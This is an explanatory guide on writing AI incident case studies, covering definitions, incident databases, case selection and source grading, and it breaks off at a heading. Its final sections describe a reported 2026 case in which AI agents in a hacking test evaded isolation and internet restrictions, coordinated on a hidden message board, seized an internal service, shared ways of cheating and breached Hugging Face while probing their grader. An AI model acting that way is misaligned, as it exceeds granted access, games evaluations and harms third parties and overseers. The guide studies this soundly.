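# Using AI incident case studies to explain risks and find interventions

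## What an AI incident case study is

An AI incident case study is a written account of one event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, with an argument about what the event shows. Regulators, legislators' staff, safety researchers and teachers use these studies to understand a risk from a real event instead of a forecast. The practice is new. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such events, opened in November 2020. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), still called "AI incident" an emerging term.

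Writers easily confuse a case study with an incident record or an incident analysis. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to rank emergency patients by urgency. One evening the system ranks a man with a heart attack as low risk, and he waits four hours and suffers permanent heart damage. An incident record would be a short database entry that lists the date, the hospital, the system and its maker, the injury, and links to two newspaper articles. An incident analysis reconstructs what happened and why. An analyst might find that the vendor had updated the model nine days earlier, that the new version treated a missing blood-pressure reading as a normal one, and that the nurses had stopped questioning the system's rankings after months of correct ones. A case study presents that analysis to an audience and adds a claim that applies beyond this hospital, for instance that hospitals should retest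 ranking systems after every update.

The three documents need different evidence. A record needs only one credible source. The analysis needs logs, the update history and interviews with staff. The claim in the case study needs reasons to think that other hospitals run the same risk, which the writer has to find elsewhere because the event cannot provide them.

### Incident, near miss and hazard

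An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of a safeguard or luck. A hazard is a broader category that includes any event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. In the hospital, the faulty update was a hazard from the day the vendor installed it. It would have caused a near miss whenever the system misranked a patient and somebody caught the error, and it caused an incident when nobody caught the error.

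Institutions draw these lines in different places. For the OECD, Perset and Aranda define an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
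- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Their notes interpret the definition broadly. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, damage to a company's reputation counts as harm to property, and deliberate misuse counts as use. A developer who infringes copyright while training a model may have caused an incident before the product reaches anyone. But the harm must have happened. An event that only "could plausibly lead" to one of the four harms is an AI hazard, a category in which Perset and Aranda expressly include near misses. For more severe harm, they add the serious AI incident, such as a death, and the AI disaster, which tests or exceeds a community's capacity to cope.

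The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines "serious incident" but not "incident", as the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) notes. Article 3(49) limits the term to four outcomes: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Under the draft guidance, a breach of the fundamental rights obligations would count only if the interference is significant and on a large scale. If a recruitment system rejects a single applicant because of her ethnicity, that is therefore an AI incident under the OECD's definition but probably not a serious incident under the EU's. The EU definition is narrower because it triggers a legal duty to report, and the Commission wants to spare authorities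 large numbers of reports that call for no action.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. Two terms in this definition matter to anyone who builds a case study from the database. "Alleged" means that the editors record what public sources claim and do not rule on whether every claim is true. The definition also covers events without a victim, because it includes "near harm".

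Atherton and McGregor differ less from the Commission's draft on causation. They ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system, and the draft applies a similar test. Neither requires the system to be the sole cause. In the draft's example of indirect causation, which is close to the hospital story, a system classifies a patient as low risk and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to spot.

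In a variant of that story, the system again ranks the man as low risk, but a nurse crossing the waiting room happens to notice his colour and takes him straight to a doctor, and he recovers fully. The OECD would class this as a hazard. Under the EU Act it is not a serious incident, because nobody was harmed. The AI Incident Database could include it as an incident if a public source documents it, because Atherton and McGregor count an event as near harm when something outside the system prevented the injury. They give the example of a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts its power. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not qualify, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm.

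The nurse is a harder case than the worker. If the hospital had assigned her to check every low ranking, she looks more like a safeguard, especially since Atherton and McGregor allow an "AI system" to include human operators and organisational workflows. An editor could defend either answer. The table applies the three definitions to this event and some similar ones.

| What happened | OECD | EU AI Act | AI Incident Database |
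|---|---|---|---|
| The patient waits and suffers lasting heart damage | AI incident, probably a serious one | Serious incident | Incident |
| A passing nurse intervenes in time | AI hazard | Not a serious incident | Incident, as near harm |
| The software detects the missing reading and withholds its ranking | AI hazard at most | Not a serious incident | Usually not an incident |
| A researcher finds the flaw in a laboratory test | AI hazard | Not a serious incident | "Issue", a separate category for harm that has yet to occur |

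The choice of definition therefore determines which events a writer finds. A writer who collects only incidents that meet the OECD's definition will miss the nurse's case, while one who uses the AI Incident Database will find it mixed in with cases of injury, and it is often impossible to tell the two kinds apart afterwards. An early classification of 100 incidents in the database by whether harm had occurred labelled 41 as harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear.

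California and New York have since defined AI incidents to include some events in which no one is hurt. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the European definitions with California's law SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models. The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" includes deaths and injuries, but also a model deceiving its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York has adopted the same definition. This is a change for case writers, because such deception now legally counts as an incident in both states, whereas the OECD would classify it as a hazard.

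### Where cases come from

Most case studies begin with a search in one of a few public collections. One of these is the AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative exists to run. Anyone can submit a source, called a "report", and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or adds to an existing one. A lawsuit over a crash already in the database, for example, becomes another report on the same incident. In 2024 the collection held over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), and it has since more than doubled. A small group does much of the work. On the contributor list, the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, has 902 new incidents and the next named person has 93.

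The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects and labels news events automatically. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news platform, which processes over 150,000 articles a day, supplies clusters of articles about the same event. Language models then label each AI-related cluster as an incident, a hazard or neither. If the articles in a cluster point to different labels, the cluster gets the most common one. About 1,000 AI-related events a day yield around ten entries, though the same document elsewhere puts the daily average at 30. The OECD does not verify the articles, and it adds new ones to an event for only four days. The monitor is therefore useful for noticing events but poor for following them up, because a court judgment that arrives two years later will not appear beside the original story. The OECD plans to add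 court rulings, regulators' decisions and direct submissions.

The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository also takes submissions from the public. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident as a sudden event that "becomes public" and "causes or potentially causes harm". In practice, incidents must also be public to enter other collections, since these collections depend on press coverage and voluntary submissions, which bias what gets recorded.

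A fourth resource, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Incident Tracker*, uses a language model to classify 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by type of risk, cause and severity. The Initiative has spot-checked the results but has not yet completed a systematic validation, and it advises users to treat the patterns as indicative. The tracker adds no events of its own, so finding an event in both the tracker and the database does not corroborate it.

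All these collections hold records, but a writer analysing an incident also needs documents that examine the event in detail. These come from three main sources. The organisation whose system was involved may publish its own account, called a post-mortem. In court cases, the parties file evidence and a judge may make findings. Regulators and accident investigators conduct official inquiries, which count as independent investigations when their authors neither built nor ran the system. Atherton and McGregor tell their editors to prefer such primary documents to news reports where the public can read and understand them. They warn that an institution's own papers can be authoritative on what it did and still "self-protective about responsibility", and recommend pairing them with independent journalism.

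### The model from aviation

Much of this apparatus is modeled on civil aviation. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, the post that introduced the AI Incident Database, explains the distinction that aviation reporting is based on. An accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but if it burns crew members first, it is an accident. The OECD uses different terms. Aviation's "incident" is close to what the OECD calls a hazard, and aviation's "accident" is what the OECD calls an incident, so a reader who comes from transport safety can easily misjudge what an "AI incident" involves.

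The model is attractive because of its feedback loop. Airlines and authorities examine accidents and near-accidents, change equipment and training in response, and examine what goes wrong next. The AI Incident Database reports that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, "in part" because of this self-examination. That qualification matters because safety systems and training improved over the same half century, and the comparison does not show how much of the fall came from incident reporting.

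The AI field has so far adopted the practice of cataloguing incidents more fully than the process of learning from them. Aviation has settled definitions, while the AI Incident Database's editors revise their rules for including events as new kinds of case arrive. Mature high-risk industries also collect near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI. They add that gathering information about incidents does not alone produce learning or reduce risk. Somebody has to analyse the event and get the result to people who can act on it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, including their thresholds for mandatory reports, their channels for voluntary ones, and how learning happens after a report is submitted.

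### The four jobs of a case study

People ask a case study to do four different things, and the evidence that suffices for one may be useless for another.

The most modest use of a case study is to show that a risk is real. If police arrest an innocent person because a facial recognition system misidentified him, the case shows that such arrests happen. One well-documented event is enough, even if its cause is unclear, but it does not show how often such events occur.

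To explain how a risk arises, a case study must also establish the mechanism behind the incident. Partnership on AI describes an automated system in China that publicly shamed a woman for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a passing bus. The vision system mistook a picture of a person for the person. Knowing that mechanism makes the case useful, rather than just odd, to an engineer who builds self-driving cars and has never worked on traffic cameras.

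A third use of a case study is to suggest interventions. In another of Partnership on AI's examples, a social network's software mistranslated a user's "good morning" as "attack them", which led to his arrest. The post proposes that networks clearly label machine translations. This is a sensible candidate, but the event alone does not show that it would have worked, since the police might have seen the label and arrested the man anyway. To evaluate the proposal, one has to ask whether the arrest would still have happened with the label, and then look at other cases and at costs.

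Case studies also help get an issue onto an agenda. Political scientists call a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that moves an issue up the agenda a focusing event. A case study can help turn an obscure event into a focusing event or give a famous event a usable interpretation. Prominence matters a great deal for this job but is a poor guide to how useful an event will be for the other three. An event that could catch a minister's attention may have left too little evidence for anyone to say why it happened. Attention also shifts over time. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts press reports into 14 themes and finds that some gain coverage while others lose it.

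Policymakers and researchers put different weight on these jobs. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, incident evidence should help governments identify AI applications that may need regulatory attention and write rules that prevent repeat incidents. Policymakers therefore need to know who was harmed and how badly, which organisation could have prevented the harm, whether existing law covers the event, and whether it is likely to recur elsewhere. They also need the facts separated from the allegations, since they may have to defend a measure to the company concerned.

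A researcher needs material that others can check and reuse: the system's version, activity logs and permissions, the dates, and a statement of what remains unknown. She also needs to know what the writer counted as one event. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, asking whether a recurring failure, or one model's harm to many people in many places, counts as one incident or many. The answer hardly matters to a minister reading about a single hospital, but it determines the result for anyone comparing that hospital with others or calculating a rate.

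## Choosing an incident and deciding what it can show

A writer can use almost any well-documented incident to show that a risk is real. To explain a mechanism or argue for a safeguard, she has to choose more carefully, because the choice limits what she can conclude. Political scientists have the same problem, since they often have only a few wars or revolutions to study. *What Is a Case Study and What Is It Good for?* (Gerring, 2004) defines a case study as the close study of one unit to understand a larger class of similar units. The writer therefore has to name the class first. The misranked heart-attack patient could be a case of a faulty software update or of staff who trust a machine too much, and the two classes call for different comparisons.

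It is better to choose an incident deliberately than at random. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, argue that random selection works for large samples but can easily produce an unrepresentative set when the researcher studies only a few cases. They recommend choosing cases for a reason the researcher can state.

### Which incident to choose

A typical case resembles most others in its class. It suits a writer who wants to know how a common kind of incident happens, since a mechanism found in it probably operates in other cases too. But it is hard to know which cases are typical. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) rated the severity of 307 incidents at 21 publicly traded US companies, classing 215 as limited and 42 as severe. By that measure, a fatal crash is not typical. But all 307 incidents came from the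 AI Incident Database, and small errors that nobody reported may be more typical still.

An extreme case has an unusually large cause or effect. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, argues that such cases often yield more information than average ones because they involve more people and more basic mechanisms. They also tend to leave more documents, because they prompt investigations that a harmless error would not. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber suspended all its self-driving operations and several states opened investigations, according to Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. But an extreme outcome may depend on a rare coincidence, in which case a measure that would have prevented it may do little about ordinary incidents.

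The first known case of a harm is useful when people doubt that the harm can occur. Abraham and colleagues date the arrival of self-driving risk in California to February 2016, when one of Google's cars reportedly collided with a bus. This is only the first known case, since an earlier incident may have gone unnoticed. First cases also become outdated quickly. The developer may have replaced the system years ago, in which case the writer has to show that current systems share the weakness.

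For a recurring failure, the writer collects several incidents with the same mechanism. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui et al., 2026), a benchmark for predicting the effects of policies, includes three such scandals. The Dutch childcare-benefits system wrongly flagged families for fraud, Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients, and errors in the British Post Office's Horizon software led to the prosecution of innocent branch managers. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, so it would not count as an AI incident, but in all three cases officials treated automated outputs as reliable, and no independent audit or appeal corrected them. Because the pattern appears in three countries, one badly run agency cannot explain it. However, the collection includes only failures. Many offices may rely on unaudited software without any scandal, and until someone examines them,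 nobody can say how much the missing audit contributed.

A near miss lets the writer study both a hazard and what kept it from causing harm. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, point out that such events are ambiguous. When a pilot narrowly avoids a collision, the airline can conclude that it came close to disaster or that its pilots can handle danger. Similarly, when a nurse happens to notice the heart-attack patient, the hospital might credit its alert staff, although the patient would have waited four hours if the nurse had taken another corridor. A writer who chooses a near miss has to establish whether whatever prevented the harm would be there next time.

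In a matched pair, the writer compares two events that are alike in most respects, but a safeguard failed in one and held in the other. This is a version of what Seawright and Gerring call the most-similar method. Suppose two hospitals install the same faulty update, and both tell nurses to recheck any patient with a missing vital sign. At one hospital the instruction is in a handbook, and the nurse on duty doesn't recheck. At the other, the screen prompts the nurse to recheck, and she catches the error. The pair is better evidence that the prompt helped than either event alone, because the update and the instruction were the same in both places and cannot explain the difference. Something else still might, such as the second hospital having twice as many nurses that night. The writer should list such differences and look for direct evidence that the prompt caused the recheck, such as a log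 entry or the nurse's own account.

Good pairs are hard to find because public collections mostly record harm and often omit the event in which the safeguard held. Sidhu and colleagues add that inconsistent definitions and reporting make individual incidents hard to compare even when both are recorded.

### What one case can establish

A single well-documented case shows that a kind of event can happen and how it happened on that occasion. In the hospital case, investigators can check each step, from the missing blood-pressure reading to the unquestioned ranking, against logs or interviews. Gerring therefore considers case studies better for identifying causal mechanisms than for estimating the size of causal effects, which requires comparing many cases.

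One case cannot show how often the event occurs, however thoroughly the writer investigates it. She picked the hospital because a patient came to harm there, and she would have the same file whether the system fails once in a thousand rankings or once in a million.

The same problem affects causes. The nurses had stopped questioning the rankings by the evening of the incident, but they presumably didn't question them on hundreds of evenings when nothing went wrong either. Their trust may have contributed to the injury. To find out how much it raises the risk, somebody would have to compare hospitals where nurses question the rankings with hospitals where they don't.

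Defenders of case studies reply that things other than frequency are also worth knowing. Flyvbjerg borrows the philosopher Karl Popper's example that one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. Some claims about AI systems are also universal. If a vendor claims that a human reviewer will always catch a dangerous ranking, a single patient whose dangerous ranking the reviewers missed refutes the claim.

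Most claims in policy debates are about tendencies, and a single failure does not contradict a vendor who says that reviewers catch 99% of errors. Even a vendor who says that reviewers catch every error can dispute whether the incident involved review. He might say that nurses who had stopped questioning the system were no longer reviewing it, so the case does not test his claim. The writer can guard against this by settling what counts as review before examining the incident, ideally in the vendor's own words from a manual or contract.

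Flyvbjerg also describes a way to learn about other places from one case. A clinic of occupational medicine wanted to know whether organic solvents caused brain damage in workers. It chose a workplace that complied with all the safety regulations, rather than a random sample, reasoning that if the damage appeared there, it would probably appear at less careful workplaces too. He calls such a workplace a critical case. A writer on hospital AI could likewise look for an incident at a hospital that retests its ranking system after every update. If that hospital missed the flaw, hospitals that never retest would probably miss it too.

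To make this inference, the writer has to know that the hospital was more careful than others and that it did not face additional risks, such as an unusual patient population. The inference also works in only one direction, because finding no problem at the most careful hospital would be little evidence about the others.

March, Sproull and Tamuz suggest that an organisation can learn more from a few events by recording more aspects of each one, collecting interpretations from people with different interests, and working through near misses and hypothetical variations. These methods improve the account of how an event happened, but they do not increase the number of independent events. The three authors also warn that members of an organisation can settle on a stable, shared but wrong interpretation of an event.

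### The missing denominator

Calculating how often something goes wrong requires both the number of times it went wrong and the number of times it could have. AI incident collections usually have only the first number. Suppose doctors use an AI tool to transcribe 2 million consultations in one year, and 40 harmful errors enter the public record. The next year they use it for 6 million consultations, and 80 errors enter the record. Recorded errors have doubled, but use has tripled, so recorded errors per million consultations have fallen by a third, from 20 to about 13.

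Even that does not prove that the tool became safer, because the number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = amount of use × harmful errors per use × share of errors that someone reports

If doctors and journalists reported one error in ten during the first year, the 40 reports represented 400 errors, or 200 per million consultations. If they lost interest and reported only one in twenty the next year, that year's 80 reports represented 1,600 errors, or 267 per million, and the tool became more dangerous. If a scandal instead led them to report one in five, the 80 reports represented 400 errors, or 67 per million, and the tool became much safer. The public would see the same number of reports in both cases.

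The yearly totals of the AI Incident Database have this problem on a larger scale. The database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, an article on Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. AI systems may have become more harmful, people may have used them more, or journalists may have covered their failures more closely. The total also depends on how many submissions the editors processed. If use grew by more than 55% and everything else stayed the same, the number of incidents per use fell. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, the database's editors connect AI's growing involvement in incidents with its wider deployment.

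Incident counts depend heavily on how the incidents are collected. Help Net Security reports that the OECD monitor's monthly count was 435 at the start of 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Neither figure is an estimate of how many incidents occurred worldwide.

Abraham and colleagues, one of whom works for the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, tested how far the database's counts can be trusted. Public health agencies have to respond to epidemics before they have complete case numbers, so they classify outbreaks by phase, such as emerging or declining. The team adapted this idea by defining six phases for AI incidents, from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to "rare and mitigated", and tried to assign phases using the database.

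Self-driving cars allowed a check of the database against official records. Companies that test them on public roads in California must report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous mileage every year, regardless of press coverage. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database never held more than four self-driving incidents in a month, while the state registered as many as 22 collisions. The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for late reporting raised the correlation only to 0.199. When Abraham and colleagues assigned phases to each series separately, the phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance.

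Some of this mismatch probably arises because the two sources cover different sets of events. The database includes crashes of Tesla cars under human supervision and a few incidents outside California, while the state counts minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. Even so, a case writer cannot infer the trend in collisions from the trend in database entries.

The mileage figures also made it possible to calculate an incident rate for December 2020 to November 2024. The number of database incidents stayed flat over that period, while incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that more driving, not worse safety, explains the number of incidents. But the evidence for a fall is weak. With so few incidents a month, a trend at least this large would appear about 27% of the time even if the true rate had not changed.

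Deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of people) have no equivalent of mileage, because nobody counts how many of them people make. Abraham and colleagues instead used the number of "stars", a kind of bookmark, that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight software projects. They halved each star's weight every 24 months and used Google search data to adjust for public attention. The adjusted series of 296 deepfake incidents rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for 43 months, although the raw counts did not surge until 2023.

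The jump remained when Abraham and colleagues shortened the half-life to 12 or 6 months, so the result depends less on one arbitrary setting. This doesn't establish that stars track use, though. A star indicates that somebody found a program interesting, and one copy of the program can produce any number of fakes. Abraham and colleagues accept that their result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, not the risk per deepfake. A writer on deepfake fraud can therefore say only that reports of it have increased, without a rate like the collisions per million miles available for self-driving cars in California.

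Abraham and colleagues expect that, without much more information about deployment, incident reports will lead people to believe that AI is becoming more dangerous when it is only becoming more common. They describe a post on the AI Incident Database's blog that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* reported that such fraud was happening "on an industrial scale" and attributed the claim to a "study".

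### What the records leave out

Missing incidents matter more because they probably differ from the recorded ones. Abraham and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database contains too few minor events and too many high-profile ones. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examined 202 privacy and ethical incidents from the AIAAIC Repository and found that AI developers and the organisations using their systems reported little themselves, so failures in internal processes were missing or underrepresented. The same study attributes many incidents to poor organisational decisions and breaches of the law. That may be true, but outsiders can also see these causes more readily than an error in how a company prepared its training data.

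Official company reports supply little of the missing information. For each of their 307 incidents, Chincholikar and Chawla searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in the 12 months after the incident. They found a specific description of the incident in four cases and a related lawsuit or investigation in another three, together 2.3% of the total. The reports contained general language about AI risk for 278 incidents, but it matched both the technology and the type of harm for only 84 of them.

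The seven exceptions mostly involved large losses or legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that bought homes with the help of an algorithm, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring its self-driving subsidiary Cruise. The seven included none of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or harmful content and none of the 57 errors by generative AI. A writer who looked for cases in these reports would conclude that AI incidents are mainly a financial and legal problem.

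The finding does not show that the companies broke the law, because no general US rule required them to disclose AI incidents and many of the events may have been too small to matter to investors. The figure of seven is slightly uncertain, because a second reviewer disagreed with the classification of all three legal cases. More importantly, Chincholikar and Chawla started from incidents that were already public, so they could not count the ones that companies kept to themselves. They also had to leave out 243 incidents at private companies and 398 whose records named no identifiable organisation.

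Some kinds of risk may hardly appear in the collections at all. Le and colleagues defined seven pathways by which a governance measure can fail and checked 26 reports from the AI Incident Database against them. Only seven reports fitted any pathway, and those seven covered just three:

- the responsible party was outside the regulator's jurisdiction;
- nobody had the authority to act on a visible violation;
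- a developer had released a model publicly and could no longer recall it.

They classified the other 19 as product harms, such as a wrongful arrest or a car crash. No report showed an owner losing control of a capability, a rule that came too late, a race between rivals who could not verify each other's restraint, or many users depending on a single provider.

A sample of 26 cannot establish that the database lacks these four pathways. If one incident in twenty followed a particular pathway, a random sample of this size would still miss it about a quarter of the time. Le and colleagues treat the result as a bound. Still, a plausible reason for the gap is that a race between states has no injured customer and no specific date. Harms that do enter a collection can also be hard to find if its categories do not fit them. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) investigates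 this problem for risks to workers in two popular incident trackers.

A writer who finds no incident should not conclude that there is no risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, advises policymakers to use case comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing alongside observed harms. When a risk has produced no incident, a writer can study a comparable failure in another industry, as long as she tells readers she is arguing by analogy.

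### A selection checklist

- Name the larger class that the incident belongs to, and the claim about that class that the case study will make.
- Choose the kind of case that suits the claim. A matched pair can support a safeguard, for example, while a first known case can only show that a harm is possible.
- Record where you searched, which other incidents you considered and why you rejected them.
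- Check that enough evidence survives to reconstruct the route, including at least one source other than the organisation involved.
- Look for an event in which the same conditions were present and no harm followed.
- If the case is meant to refute a general claim, write the claim down first, in its defenders' own words.
- Give a rate only if somebody has measured use. Otherwise give the count, the collection it comes from and the period it covers.

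## Establishing what happened

A writer has to establish the facts of an incident before explaining it. Early accounts are usually incomplete, and the organisation with the best information often has the most to lose by publishing it.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, is a useful example because several parties have described it in detail. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access. Some got around both restrictions, exchanged findings on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face.

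### Building a timeline

The basic working document is a timeline with one row per event. Each row gives the date, the event in plain words, the source, and a label for the strength of the evidence. Three labels are enough:

- "established", if two sources with separate access to the event agree, or if an outsider has checked the original record;
- "claimed", if one party says so and no outsider has checked;
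- "inferred", if somebody worked it out from other facts.

In the case of the misranked heart-attack patient, the date of the faulty update counts as established if the vendor's release notes and the hospital's server log agree on it. The vendor's assurance that it tested the update is a claim. The conclusion that the nurses trusted the system too much is an inference, because no log records how much they trusted it.

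The labels apply to statements rather than documents, because one report can contain all three kinds of statement. Two sources are separate only if they got the information independently, so ten newspaper articles based on one press release count as a single source.

When a fact changes, the writer should add the new version with its date and the reason for the change, and keep the old one visible. Readers may have cited the old version, and the sequence of corrections shows what each party knew and when. She should also save a dated copy of every web page she uses, because organisations edit them.

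### Grading the sources

A writer can start by roughly ranking the sources, with findings by courts and official inquiries first, then independent investigations, post-mortems, victims' accounts and press reports. But the best source depends on the fact in question. For example, Hugging Face knows best what the intruders reached on its servers, and only OpenAI knows when its alarms went off.

Courts and official inquiries rank first as sources because they can compel people to hand over documents and answer questions. But they are slow, and they examine legal questions, which may not include how a model came to behave as it did. A party's court filing is only a claim until a judge rules on it. Writers who covered the Hugging Face attack that summer had no findings from a court or inquiry to use. A bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September 2026 would create a federal board to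 investigate major incidents, according to ExecutiveGov.

Independent investigators have less reason to protect the company, but they usually see only what it shows them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by Wijk and Cotra of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They worked at OpenAI's premises and studied the attack using data that OpenAI supplied.

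A company that writes a post-mortem has the logs and can question every colleague involved, but it also decides where the account starts and what to leave out. In late August 2026, two outside researchers searching the open web found more than 15,000 edits on a German-language site for programmers. They traced the edits to OpenAI agents that had used the site in May to share ways of cheating on tasks. OpenAI officials had known about this for weeks without making it public, The Next Web reported, citing Reuters.

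Admissions that hurt a company deserve more trust than its reassurances, because the company has little reason to invent them. For example, OpenAI wrote in its August 26 technical report that staff had investigated a warning in June and let the test continue.

Victims can describe the harm well, but the cause often lies in somebody else's systems. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) listed what the intruder had reached and how the company had responded, but the company could not name the model behind the attack. It considered a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had broken, or an unrestricted model that anyone can download, and both guesses were wrong. Victims may also want something from the other party. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI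 for $100 million in computing resources for cyber defence. A case study should mention this request, though it doesn't make Hugging Face's account false.

Journalists work fast and sometimes uncover what every party left out, as with the German site, but they also condense details. Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI had asked the outside investigators to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. The investigators reported that the agreed period began on June 26, although nearly all the material they read dated from July 7 or later. The writer should check such details against a primary document, where one exists, before repeating them.

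### How the account changed

On July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, the OECD's incident monitor listed it. The summary, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (OECD, 2026), attributed the breach to "an autonomous AI agent" and named no developer, which was a fair account of what the public knew. The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. The monitor soon stops adding articles to an event, so a writer who starts from such an entry has to look elsewhere for later corrections.

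In its announcement, OpenAI described one of the models as "pre-release". A week later, it added that this model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. It put the dated update above the original text, which it kept, so readers can see what changed.

At the end of July, Hugging Face, the victim, had still published far more about the attack than OpenAI, the developer. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23 printed pages with OpenAI's seven bullet points. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the longer account. Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from July 9 to July 13 by matching logs the agents had left on an outside service with its own. A case study written at the end of July could have followed the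 attack almost hour by hour, but would have contained little about the preceding two months at OpenAI.

That history came out mainly in August, first in a presentation at the Black Hat security conference and then in OpenAI's 37-page technical report. The outside investigators published their 91-page report the same day. The table shows part of a timeline a writer could build from these documents.

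| Date in 2026 | Event | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | OpenAI | Claimed |
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI | Claimed, against its own interest |
| June 27 | Responders trace an alert to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop | OpenAI | Claimed, against its own interest |
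| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service, and shuts the service down | OpenAI | Claimed |
| July 8 | Agents start a new message board | OpenAI; Wijk and colleagues | Established |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face; OpenAI; Wijk and colleagues | Established |
| July 11–13 | The agents' main aim is to learn how a program grades their answers | Wijk and colleagues | Inferred |
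| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was behind it | Hugging Face | Established |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity in its own network leads OpenAI to investigate | OpenAI | Claimed |
| July 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible | OpenAI | Established |

Comparing the dates prevents some misreadings. OpenAI's alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended and three days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. In its July announcement, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Without the dates, a reader could take this to mean that OpenAI caught the attack.

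The timeline should also include small discrepancies. Wijk and colleagues date the start of the ExploitGym runs to July 8 in their main text and to July 7 in a footnote. The two dates may refer to different batches of agents. A writer who cannot resolve the discrepancy should give both dates.

The accounts differ more seriously about the agents' motive. In July, OpenAI wrote that the agents had broken in to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the program that would grade them. According to their report, agents had found a way to produce correct answers within hours of setting up the message board. But the agents' written reasoning shows that they expected the grader to reject any answer obtained by forbidden means. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check for this, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

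OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, accepts much of this but still calls the search for solutions online a primary driver. The difference affects what a writer might recommend. Keeping test solutions off the internet looks like an obvious remedy if the agents were looking for answers, but it would help less if they were trying to work out how they were graded.

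### The warnings OpenAI missed

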